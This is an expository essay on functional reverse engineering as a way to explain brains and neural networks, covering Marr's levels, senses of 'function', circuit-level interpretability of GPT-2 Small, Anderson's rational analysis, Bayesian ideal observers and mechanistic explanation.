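# Functional reverse engineering as a method for understanding cognition in brains and AI systems

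## Reverse engineering, levels of explanation and the senses of function

Functional reverse engineering is an approach to explaining brains and the artificial neural networks behind current AI, systems that think or seem to think. A researcher starts with a finished system that came without documentation, works out what it computes and why that computation suits its task, and then checks the answer against the system's parts. The phrase describes an approach rather than a school, and many people who work this way would call their work computational neuroscience, cognitive modelling or interpretability.

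Functional reverse engineering starts from the question of whether knowing every weight in a network, or every synapse in a brain, would be enough for scientists to understand how it thinks.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks already have the weights. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. The *weights* are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. They determine how much each unit's output counts in the sums of the units after it, much as the strength of a synapse determines how much one nerve cell affects another. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to an output, so they change with every input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read both exactly.

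That turns out to be less help than one might expect. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that after training researchers can inspect anything in it they like. Yet nobody they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. One could write out a whole language model as a single enormous formula, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes, and the formula would still not explain why the model behaves as it does in a given context. Biology has a parallel in the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the map alone did not suffice to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. (The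 worm is the weaker case, since a wiring map leaves out much of what passes along the wires.)

The 2019 verdict is now partly out of date. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. But knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to understand how the neurons produce an answer together, and researchers still disagree about what else is needed. Two months after Cammarata's essay, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had moved its main effort from fully understanding the mechanisms of networks to nearer-term safety work.

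### What "reverse engineering" can mean

The standard definition of reverse engineering comes from software. Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross published it in 1990, when engineers were using the term in several conflicting ways. *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, from the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering, restates it as analysing a system to identify its components and their relationships, and to represent the system "in another form or at a higher level of abstraction". Ordinary engineering goes the other way, from the abstract design to the physical thing.

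Marcin Miłkowski points out in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* that this definition refers neither to function nor to any capacity of the system as a whole. Philosophers tend to mean more by the term. Daniel Dennett, whom Miłkowski quotes, took reverse engineering to be the interpretation of an existing artefact through the design considerations that must have governed its making. The software taxonomy has a separate entry for roughly this, *design recovery*, in which the analyst uses domain knowledge, outside information and deduction to find abstractions that inspecting the system would not yield. Functional reverse engineering is closer to design recovery than to the definition above.

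The popular claim that cognitive science is reverse engineering can therefore say very different things, and Miłkowski separates three of them.

It can mean that cognitive scientists infer something's function (what it does, or what evolution shaped it to do) from its structure. He considers this a substantial claim and finds many examples in evolutionary psychology.

The claim that researchers reverse engineer cognition can mean that they decompose a cognitive system into parts. This is nearly trivial, because almost every science of complex things takes them apart and redescribes them more abstractly. On this reading, any mechanistic explanation would count as reverse engineering. The claim assumes only that a cognitive system has at least two components. Even so, Andreas Schierwagen has argued that evolution has made biological cognition too complex for any such strategy to work. Miłkowski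 replies that this argument attributes to defenders of decomposition a premise they reject, that the capacities of a whole must simply be the sum of its parts' capacities.

Reverse engineering can also mean rebuilding the system in another medium and learning from the replica. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did this with human problem solving. They broke it into single operations that matched what their subjects said aloud while working, wrote the operations into a computer program, and compared the program's performance with the subjects' reports and eye movements. A replica may give the same outputs for the same inputs, which Jerry Fodor called weak equivalence, or it may also produce them by the same causal process, which he called strong equivalence. Miłkowski thinks only strong equivalence explains the original, because a weakly equivalent program just proves that some way of doing the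 job exists. He also borrows Fred Dretske's maxim that if you can't make something, you don't know how it works, but he doesn't take success in making it as proof of understanding. That caution seems wise now, because companies routinely make language models by training them, and nobody has learned from doing so how the finished models work.

### Marr's three levels

If a list of parts is too low a level of description, the usual account of the other levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) set out three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information, and he illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

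- The *computational level* concerns what the machine computes and why: the register adds, because addition is the operation that fits the rules for combining prices, such as the rule that the order of the goods must not affect the bill.
- The *algorithmic level* concerns the representations and steps: the register uses decimal numerals, adds the smallest digits first and carries.
- The *implementation level* concerns the physical realisation: gears in an old register, transistors in a newer one.

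The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register with different hardware, and a register that worked in binary would still add. For the same reason, some facts are better explained at one level than another. Marr attributed the afterimage from staring at a light bulb mainly to the physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that appears to flip between two orientations. He thought few people would accept an explanation of the flipping, however detailed about neurons, that left out the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional readings.

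The computational level covers what a system computes and why, and a *specification* states both. Marr wanted research to begin at this level because he thought nobody could make sense of the neurons without knowing what problem they help to solve.

It is easy to apply the levels to the process of training a network instead of to the trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe earlier work that did this. For a network that learns to play games, the computational level was the task of choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithmic level was the training algorithm, and the implementation level was the choice of architecture and software. This description is accurate, but it leaves out the procedure the trained network follows when it picks a move. Applying the levels to the trained network requires some interpretation of its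 activations and operations. Without that, one can only label the activations "representations" and the whole sequence of arithmetic the "algorithm", which just renames the items in the inventory.

### Four senses of "function"

The word "functional" carries its own ambiguity, and arguments about reverse engineering often slide between its senses without anyone noticing.

In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Addition, for example, maps the pair 3 and 4 to 7. Two cash registers that always print the same total for the same inputs compute the same function, even if they work differently inside.

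Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined a part's function as its causal role in a larger system. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them one must cite to explain how the line makes its product. A function in this sense is always relative to some capacity of the larger system that one wants to explain.

A rival, historical account defines the function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out this view in detail. The account grew out of Larry Wright's formula, in which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. It distinguishes functions from accidental benefits. For example, noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function because it is not why people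 have noses.

Finally, a function can be the purpose a designer had in mind. Cummins gives the example of the upright piece on a sundial. We can explain why it is there by saying that it casts a shadow to show the hour, because somebody put it there for that reason. If it had fallen into place when an old building collapsed, people could still tell the time by it, but the explanation would be false.

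The heart shows how the four senses differ. As a mapping, it turns incoming blood and nerve signals into a flow with a certain pressure and rhythm, and a good enough mechanical pump could match it. Its causal role is to pump when the question is how the body moves oxygen around. If the question were how the circulation makes its characteristic noise, a true explanation could cite the heart's thumping. Cummins accepts this but thinks the explanation hardly worth giving, because when noisy parts make a noisy whole, their organisation explains almost nothing. The heart's selected effect is pumping, not thumping, whatever the question. Only an artificial heart has a designer's purpose.

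The difference matters most when things go wrong. Suppose a heart has a hole in its inner wall and moves too little blood to sustain life. It still has the function of circulating the blood on the selected-effect view, and is failing at it, but on Cummins's view it lacks that function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Anyone who wants to say that a brain or a network has made an error needs a standard to judge it by, and neither an input-output mapping nor a causal role provides one. In a specification, the "why" has to supply that standard.

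### Circuits, and what an intervention can show

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020, and complain that it now covers nearly any study of language models. Reverse engineering was the guiding analogy from early on, and an influential 2021 definition compared the researcher to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the work as breaking the network into components and then describing the functional role of each, ideally in terms of both what activates it and what its activity causes. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task.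 On its own, it should perform that task nearly as well as the full model.

Researchers test such a proposal by deleting a component, or by swapping in the activity it had on a different input, and seeing what changes. Deletion (*ablation*) in practice often means replacing the component's activation with an average over many inputs. These interventions give better evidence than observation alone, because activations often contain information that the network never uses. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a change in behaviour shows only that the component is causally relevant to it. The same change may fit several accounts of what the component does.

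*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually thorough example from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A language model gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An *attention head* is a component that carries information from earlier words to the current position. Earlier researchers had tested the model on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone, so that the next word should be "John". They found that certain heads consistently lowered the score of the right name. These heads look like faults if they are judged on that task alone.

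One of these heads looks quite different across ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. On balance, the head improves the model's predictions. Part of the evidence for this suppression comes directly from the weights. For about 85 per cent of the model's vocabulary, when the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten whose scores it lowers most.

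McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except the proposed mechanism and measured how far the model's predictions drifted from the originals. Their score was 1 − (drift with only the mechanism left ÷ drift with the head's direct effect deleted), so 1 would mean the mechanism accounts for the whole effect and 0 would mean keeping it is no better than deletion. The mechanism scored 76.9 per cent. Unlike deleting the whole head, this gives evidence about the head's role and not just its relevance, but nearly a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, as does exactly when and how strongly the suppression operates.

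The head's function also depends on which sense of the word is used. In the causal-role sense, it hinders the model in naming John but helps it predict text in general. No engineer gave it a purpose. The closest thing to a selected-effect question is whether training kept the head *because* it suppresses copying, and McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why models form such heads.

Deletion can also mislead researchers about how much a part matters. Three other heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output, and when researchers delete them, later heads partly make up for the loss. Some of this *self-repair* occurs because copy suppression stops when there is no copied name to suppress; the two suppressing heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task. Similarly, Hu and colleagues report that silencing a song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at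 once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The effect of an intervention depends on both the part and how the rest of the system responds, which is one reason philosophers of mechanism have tried to formulate a formal test for claims about what a part contributes.

### Four positions

People who agree on all these distinctions still disagree about what would count as understanding a mind or a network.

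Some hold that explanation has to start from a specification, because without one nobody knows what the parts are supposed to achieve.

Mechanists answer that a system's behaviour stays unexplained until someone has shown which parts produce it and how they are organised.

A more pessimistic group thinks the whole aim is too ambitious, because a brain or a large network may have no accurate description short enough for a person to understand.

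Others find it too narrow, because studying the computations inside a finished system can leave out the history that shaped the system and the body and surroundings in which it works.

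## The case for specifying what is computed and why

In the 1960s, Marr still expected physiologists to explain perception by studying the brain cell by cell, and their findings gave him good reason to. Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that fired hardest when something like a small black disc moved to and fro, and the same disc made a live frog turn, jump and snap. Researchers later found cells in the cortex that responded to hands. Marr published a theory of the cerebellum, a region involved in learning movements, in which each of 15 million cells could learn to recognise more than 200 patterns.

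Marr lost faith when he considered what anyone could do with such results. Even if his theory was correct, he wrote in *Vision*, it would not help an engineer program a mechanical arm. The theory implied that the arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but did not explain why or what to put in it. Finding a hand cell did not enable anyone to build one either. Marr moved to the AI laboratory at MIT, on the principle that people learn what is difficult about a task by trying to do it. Even finding the edges in a picture proved hard there. Edges that matter to the three-dimensional scene often produce no change in the image's brightness, and any textured surface produces many edges that don't matter.

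Marr concluded that the field lacked an account of what perception has to compute. Studying perception through neurons alone was like "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", because feathers and wing shapes make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He made the same argument about the ganglion cells of the retina. Light in a small round patch excites such a cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Anatomists can trace the wiring that produces this pattern, but explaining why the patch is round and why the two regions oppose each other also requires a theory of how to detect changes of brightness in an image.

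The comparison with flight shows that anatomy is not enough, but not that research has to begin with the task. Marr claimed only that an algorithm is likely to be easier to understand through the problem it solves than through the hardware it runs on. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, think even this now looks overstated, because Marr could not have foreseen how much brain imaging and neural network models would help researchers who start from the hardware. A theory can also have the right form and be false. Marr did not believe Land and McCann's theory of colour vision, though he admired it for stating clearly what to compute and on what physical assumptions.

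In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, Dennett (1994) described the same idea in engineering terms, as interpreting an artefact through its "design considerations". He had earlier called this "artifact hermeneutics" in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, where he compared it with interpreting texts, people and organisms. Dennett thought that he, Marr and Allen Newell all assumed one could state a cognitive system's function independently of the other levels. He also thought Marr's approach idealised the design problem by taking for granted that vision has a function one can state and that the machinery carries it out optimally.

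### The cash register

Marr's supermarket cash register is a small but complete example of arguing from why something is computed to what is computed. Readers already know what a cash register computes, so they can check whether the argument works.

Marr listed four things that shoppers expect of a bill, and wrote that it is a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition. They do not. Imagine a register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and prints the cube root of the result. Writing x ∘ y for the total it prints for prices x and y, one can check it against Marr's rules:

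| What shoppers expect | In symbols | The cube-root register |
|---|---|---|
| Buying nothing adds nothing to the bill | x ∘ 0 = x | ∛(x³ + 0) = x |
| The order of the goods is irrelevant | x ∘ y = y ∘ x | x³ + y³ = y³ + x³ |
| Splitting the goods into piles is irrelevant | (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z) | both sides are ∛(x³ + y³ + z³) |
| A refund cancels a purchase | x ∘ (−x) = 0 | ∛(x³ − x³) = 0 |

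It passes all four, but it totals two items priced at 1 as ∛2, or about 1.26, and eight such items as only 2.

Suppose a register replaces each price with another number by some reversible rule, adds the new numbers, and then reverses the rule. Order and grouping cannot affect the total, because the middle step is ordinary addition. The other two conditions also hold if the rule leaves zero unchanged and treats a refund as the negative of the purchase. Cubes, fifth powers and all other odd powers work, so infinitely many different registers satisfy Marr's conditions.

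Shoppers also expect the total to become a hundred times larger if a shop converts its prices from pounds to pence, but adding this requirement does not fix the problem. The cube-root register meets it too, because the factor of 100 can be taken outside the cube root.

The rule that *n* items at one penny each cost *n* pence excludes it. This rule is so obvious that it is easy to leave out, but adding it to Marr's conditions leaves addition as the only possible operation, at least for prices in whole pence. Suppose one item costs 3p and another 4p. The first costs the same as three penny items, and the second the same as four. The grouping rule lets the shopper combine these into one pile of seven penny items, which costs 7p. The same reasoning works for any two prices, and the refund rule extends it to negative amounts.

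The reasons why a system computes something determine what it computes only if they are complete. Marr's four reasons are all true of shops, but together they don't determine the operation. This does no harm with a cash register, because everyone already knows that it adds and assumes so without noticing. A researcher studying an unfamiliar brain area lacks that knowledge, and could easily show that a proposed function meets every constraint on the list without ever checking whether a rival function does too.

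### What the "why" refers to

The missing rule is a fact about shops, and opening the cash register would not reveal it. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts belong to the computational level.

In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Frances Egan argues that computational theories classify mental states without essential reference to the subject's environment. In Marr's account, for example, the retina blurs the image and then computes a second derivative, which measures how fast the rate of change in brightness is itself changing. Marr wrote this as ∇²G∗I, where I is the image, G is a bell-shaped blur and ∇² is the second derivative. The result passes through zero where brightness changes sharply. On Egan's reading, the formula is the computational theory, and talk of edges is a gloss that connects the mathematics to what people wanted explained. Shagrir and Bechtel,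 in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, quote her remark that for the device as such "it does not matter that input values represent light intensities". This view is attractive to a reverse engineer, who could then establish the specification from the system alone.

Shagrir and Bechtel accept this as an account of the "what" but think Egan has left out the "why". They argue that by "why" Marr meant the facts about the physical world that make a computation suitable for its task. Their main example is stereo vision. To judge depth from two eyes, the visual system first has to match elements in the left image with elements in the right. If each image contains four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairs, of which four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed that the system computes a pairing in which each dot has at most one partner and disparity (the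 difference between a dot's positions in the two images) varies smoothly almost everywhere.

Nothing in the two images justifies either condition. The justification is that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and that matter forms objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. In a world of spiky objects the same brain could compute the same function and fail to match anything. (The two conditions may not be quite complete either. If the dots are evenly spaced, one can match the first on the left with the second on the right, the second with the third and so on, and break neither condition. This leaves a dot without a partner in each eye, so a further demand for as many matches as possible would exclude it.)

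This seems a better-supported reading of Marr than Egan's. After describing the filters in the retina, Marr wrote that "We have no right to call these edges" until someone has said why. This reading also gives a standard of error, which an input-output mapping lacks. The cube-root register computes cube roots of sums of cubes perfectly, and its total of 1.26 is a mistake only because the register is used in a shop. *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision* likewise treats Marr's shopping rules as a model for facts about a perceiver's relation to its surroundings. Shagrir and Bechtel do grant Egan that what the cells represent explains nothing at this level, and insist only on the facts about the environment.

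Shagrir and Bechtel suggest that a computation fits its task because the brain mirrors a relation in the world. For example, brightness changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, and the retina computes sharp changes of brightness. Rumana's *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* proposes that a mechanism fits a task by satisfying the task's constraints. Marr's cash register seems closer to Rumana's account, since Marr argued from rules that any acceptable total must obey and did not claim that the register resembles anything.

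### Rational analysis

Physics supplies many of the constraints on vision, but it is less obvious what would constrain memory or categorization. The psychologist John Anderson spent fifteen years designing cognitive architectures, which are general models of the mind's mechanisms, before deciding that Marr's approach would also work for memory and categorization.

Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, started from the principle that the cognitive system always acts so as to optimise the adaptation of behaviour. He declined to derive this from evolution, which he thought often fails to optimise, and treated it as a hypothesis to judge by its predictions. He set out the method, *rational analysis*, in six steps, and developed it in his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought*:

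1. State precisely what the goals of the cognitive system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal given steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare the prediction with published experiments.
6. If it is wrong, revise and go round again.

Human memory looks like a poor candidate, since people usually compare it unfavourably with a computer's. Anderson compared it with a library's search system, which cannot know which book a reader wants and can only rank books by how probably each is the one. Let *p* be the probability that a particular memory is needed now. Searching stops paying when

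p × (cost of missing a needed memory) < (1 − p) × (cost of retrieving a useless one).

If failing to retrieve a needed memory is 99 times as bad as retrieving a useless one, the system should not retrieve any memory whose chance of being needed is below one in a hundred.

To estimate *p* directly, researchers would have to follow people around and record every fact they used. Anderson turned instead to data on library loans. He modeled loans as random, except that books differ in popularity and their popularity fades with time. He then derived how the need for an item depends on how often people have used it and how long ago it entered the collection. The result reproduced the known curves for forgetting and for practice, in which response times fall as a power of the amount of practice.

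The other case from memory is the *fan effect*. The more facts people learn about a lawyer, the longer they take to recognise any one of them. In Anderson's own architecture, this happens because a fixed amount of activation is divided among more links. On the rational analysis, each of *n* facts has only a 1/*n* chance of being the relevant one, so memory should give each one a lower priority as *n* grows. In an experiment he had run in 1976, Anderson varied the number of facts separately from the probability that he would test each one, and response times followed the probability.

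Anderson concluded that the real explanation of such effects lies in the outside world, not in internal mechanisms. That seems too strong. Soar, a rival architecture, also produces the practice curve, by merging steps that often occur together, and Anderson allowed that the mind might adapt to its environment in that way. His analysis explains why the curve has its shape but not how people produce it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers no longer treat explanations based on the environment and on mechanisms as competing, and a later version of Anderson's architecture takes its formulas for the strength of a memory from his rational analysis.

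### What a specification is good for

The most practical argument for starting with a specification is that it narrows the search for a mechanism. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, the thought behind Marr's method is that it would be practically impossible to extract the function from the neurons, so one should look for it in the world and then consider only mechanisms that could compute it. It is hard to say how much this narrows the search. Marr and Poggio published two different algorithms for stereo matching, in 1976 and 1979, based on the same computational theory, and it took experiments on human vision to persuade them that the brain does not use the earlier one. The specification may also change during the research. Early biochemical geneticists tried to explain how genes produce visible traits, until George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work led them to redescribe genes as producing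 enzymes.

The study of human choice shows most clearly how a specification can serve as a standard of error. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, compare the cash register to decision theory, in which a few axioms about rational choice imply that one should maximise expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later showed that people systematically break these axioms, which nobody could have discovered without the axioms. Ku and colleagues recommend using such departures to identify what needs explaining at the lower levels. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, similarly think that logic and grammar describe the problems human minds have to solve, while neural networks give an increasingly good account of how minds approximate the solutions, including mistakes such as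 judging an argument's validity partly by whether one believes its conclusion.

Finally, a specification covers inputs that nobody has tried. Marr complained that the only way to find out whether many early AI programs could handle a case was to run them on it. Someone who knows that stereo matching relies on smooth surfaces can predict where it will fail. But this works only if the system computes the specified function and doesn't just match it on the inputs tested so far, the way the cube-root register matches addition on single-item bills.

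### From specification to mechanism

Getting from a specification to a mechanism takes further work, and Zednik and Jäkel give a detailed account of how one large group of researchers does it. Bayesian cognitive scientists treat perception and thought as inference under uncertainty. In Zednik and Jäkel's example, an experimenter shows people white bars one at a time and asks whether each belongs to category A or category B. Half the bars come from each category. A-bars average 10 cm and B-bars 12 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so the categories overlap. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a bar of length *x* belongs to category *Y*:

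p(Y | x) = p(x | Y) × p(Y) / p(x)

Here p(Y), the *prior*, is how common the category is, and p(x | Y), the *likelihood*, is how readily the category produces bars of that length. At 11 cm, the two categories are equally probable. At 11.5 cm, B is about 2.7 times as probable as A. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to answer A below 11 cm and B above. Researchers call a model that follows the best policy an *ideal observer*.

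Unlike the ideal observer, real people vary in their answers near the boundary, and some of them lean towards A. Zednik and Jäkel describe four ways in which the modeller can then adjust the ideal observer until it fits. The modeller can add noise to represent the limits of eyesight, or suppose that people have adapted to a natural environment in which short things are more common. The other two options are to attribute to people mistaken beliefs about the frequencies or a private preference for the button that is easier to reach, and to give up on optimality and build some error into the model. There are no agreed rules for choosing among the four.

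Next the modeller has to choose an algorithm that would produce the behaviour, and then a way for neurons to carry it out. There are far too many possibilities to search them all for either choice, so researchers use rules of thumb. In the *push-down heuristic*, they suppose that the brain runs the same procedure they used to calculate the ideal answer. They also borrow algorithms from statistics and machine learning, and favour those that would work for many tasks or fit within the known limits of memory and attention. Adam Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms for approximating Anderson's model of categorisation. People's categories depend on the order in which they see the examples, which favoured the particle filter, an algorithm that processes examples one at a time.

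Pushing down gives a researcher a hypothesis but no evidence for it. In the bar task, someone who applies Bayes' theorem to each bar and someone who just compares it with a remembered length of 11 cm will give identical answers. Zednik and Jäkel therefore reject some neuroscientists' inference that because people behave almost optimally, their neurons must represent probabilities.

Changing the task can distinguish the two algorithms. If the experimenter announces that 80 per cent of the bars will now be A-bars, the ideal boundary moves to 11 + ½ ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 11.7 cm. A person who calculates with the prior should shift their boundary at once, while a person who remembers a boundary has no reason to shift it until they have made many mistakes. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), Xue and Rahnev proposed a larger version of this test, combining four priors, four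 reward schemes and four levels of visual contrast into 64 conditions. They report that such comparisons have so far favoured models that do not use Bayes' rule in one area, people's confidence in their own perceptual judgements. They call this evidence preliminary and add that even repeated failures of this kind would not refute Bayesian models at the computational level.

### The circularity charge

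Critics object to this immunity. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis have called ideal observers unfalsifiable "just-so stories". The charge rests on the fact that any behaviour is optimal for some problem. Whatever a person does, a theorist can declare that doing exactly this was the goal, and the behaviour then counts as perfect.

The bar task shows how easily it can happen. Suppose that someone's boundary is at 11.7 cm although the experimenter is still showing equal numbers of A-bars and B-bars. The person may believe that A-bars are four times as common. Or the person may believe that the categories are equally common and mind four times as much about calling an A-bar "B" as about the opposite mistake. Either way, the optimal boundary is

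11 + ½ ln(prior odds of A × relative cost of missing an A),

and since only the product of the two quantities matters, the answers cannot reveal which of them is unusual. A modeller who is free to choose either can explain a boundary anywhere. Anderson's sixth step, in which the theorist revises the assumptions and tries again, leaves room for exactly this.

The reply is that researchers must fix the assumptions independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Anderson counted it as an advantage of his method that its assumptions mostly concern the world outside the head, where other people can check them. The library loans were a first attempt, although they showed only how people use libraries. Later, Anderson and Lael Schooler used headlines in the *New York Times*. A word in a headline requires readers to recall what it refers to, so the pattern in which words recur is a rough record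 of the demands on their memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the pattern resembled the one Anderson had assumed and matched the general shape of human memory, but that there was too little data for quantitative predictions. Much larger collections of posts from Twitter and Reddit have since led to changes in the model, and to precise predictions for further experiments. (For language models, Ku and colleagues note, people wrote the training objective themselves, so researchers can start from that.)

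The reply is good where someone has done this work, but mostly nobody has. The same encyclopedia entry acknowledges that most models built by rational analysis lack hard evidence that they describe the environments people live in, and that the analyses tend to reconstruct known results. The charge therefore applies to many published analyses, but not to the method.

Independent measurement alone does not establish that people behave as they do *because* it is optimal. David Danks, whose argument Zednik and Jäkel take up, points out that people might act optimally through historical accident, or because they have no other option. A researcher also needs evidence that the behaviour's optimality influenced how it evolved or how people learned it.

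## The case for explaining by mechanism

Even the best-supported specification describes only what a system does and why it makes sense to do it. Mechanists think this identifies what needs explaining but doesn't explain it. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate the problem with the old joke that sleeping pills work because they have a "dormitive virtue". Saying that the hippocampus encodes memories because that is its function explains no more than the joke does.

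A general rule can still explain particular events. Siegel and Craver's example is the gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a quantity of gas. If Anna's balloon popped because she was heating it with a hair dryer, the law helps explain why, because we can use it to work out what would have happened at a lower temperature. This is an *etiological* explanation, one that cites earlier causes. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it is only a more precise statement of that fact. That requires a *constitutive* explanation, which describes the parts and how they work together. Similarly, "the register adds" helps explain why today's bill came to 7p when the cashier entered 3p and 4p, but not how the register adds.

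Mechanists accept that natural selection can explain why kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood, and that the arrangement of the kidney's parts explains how they do it. But they deny that a specification can explain how a system does something.

### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a test known as the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. A model explains how a system produces some behaviour to the extent that

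- the variables in the model correspond to parts of the mechanism, to what the parts do, or to how they are organised, and
- the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts.

One of their test cases is a model of finger movements by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. If people wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. Let φ be the difference in phase between the fingers, which is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement. The model is

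dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Near φ = π, small disturbances die away only if 4b is greater than a, so the parallel pattern collapses once b/a drops below a quarter. Near φ = 0 they always die away. The equation therefore predicts the switch, and also that slowing down again will not reverse it. But nothing in it stands for a muscle, a nerve or a brain region, so by Kaplan and Craver's test it describes the switch very well and does not explain it. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) extends the requirement to the artificial networks that neuroscientists use as models of the brain.

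Siegel and Craver argue that 3M requires a model to reveal only some of the mechanism, and that adding more detail does not automatically improve an explanation. They are replying to critics, who often take 3M to demand as much detail as possible. That reading has some basis in Kaplan's 2011 claim that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. If Kaplan's claim is right, the ideal explanation of a neural network would be close to a full list of its weights, which researchers already have and do not find enlightening. Siegel and Craver's version avoids this result, but it needs an account of which details are relevant, which they count among the unsolved problems.

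### Mechanism sketches

Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. A diagram of memory might show a short-term store feeding a long-term store, but not where either is in the brain. Philosophers call this *functional analysis*, and many have thought it a separate kind of explanation, independent of neuroscience. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver disagree. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini describes functional analyses as mechanistic explanations with some of the structure left out. Anyone who draws a short-term store implies that something in the brain does the storing. Once neuroscientists find out what it is and how it works, the sketch becomes a full explanation. If nothing in the brain does that job, the diagram is wrong, even if it fits the behaviour well.

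In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis disputes three separate claims: that functional analysis is not a distinct kind of explanation, that it is a kind of mechanistic explanation, and that it is unsatisfactory until someone completes it. Barberis regards functional and mechanistic explanations as two varieties of explanation by idealised model. The third claim looks the weakest, because adding detail to a model need not make it more useful, just as adding streets to an underground railway map would not make it easier for passengers to use.

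According to *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation if what a task is does not depend on the mechanism that performs it. The cash register suggests that this is true of some tasks, since the rule about penny items came from shops rather than from the machine's gears. So Piccinini and Craver's claim is convincing for the steps in a functional analysis, but less so for the part of a specification that explains why the task is performed.

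### Equivalence and breakdown

The strongest reason for looking at the parts is that a specification leaves open how the system does its job. In Fodor's terms, two systems that meet the same specification are weakly equivalent, but they may not share the causal process that strong equivalence requires. For example, one of Marr's rules for addition is that (x + y) + z must equal x + (y + z). This rule guarantees that a machine that adds the first two of three prices first will always print the same total as one that starts with the last two, so a researcher who had only the bills could never tell the machines apart.

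They might come apart when they break. Take a decimal register and a binary one, both working perfectly, and suppose that in each of them the carry out of the lowest place stops working:

| Sum | Correct total | Broken decimal register | Broken binary register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 + 6 | 14 | 4 | 14 |

The decimal register now gives a wrong answer whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and the binary register does so whenever both numbers are odd. Nobody could predict either pattern or know what to repair from the specification alone.

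Miłkowski compares two computers that ran the same software on different hardware. The IBM 7090 was a version of the IBM 709 with transistors in place of vacuum tubes. It was faster, and transistors fail in different ways from tubes. Miłkowski argues that if the capacity to be explained is running the software, these differences matter no more than the colour of the paint on a wind tunnel. If speed and breakdown are part of the capacity, then the two machines have different capacities. This seems right, but mechanists still have a good practical argument, because people who study brains usually want to know why they fail. Some researchers who model impulsive behaviour would extend Marr's computational level to cover how a system breaks down.

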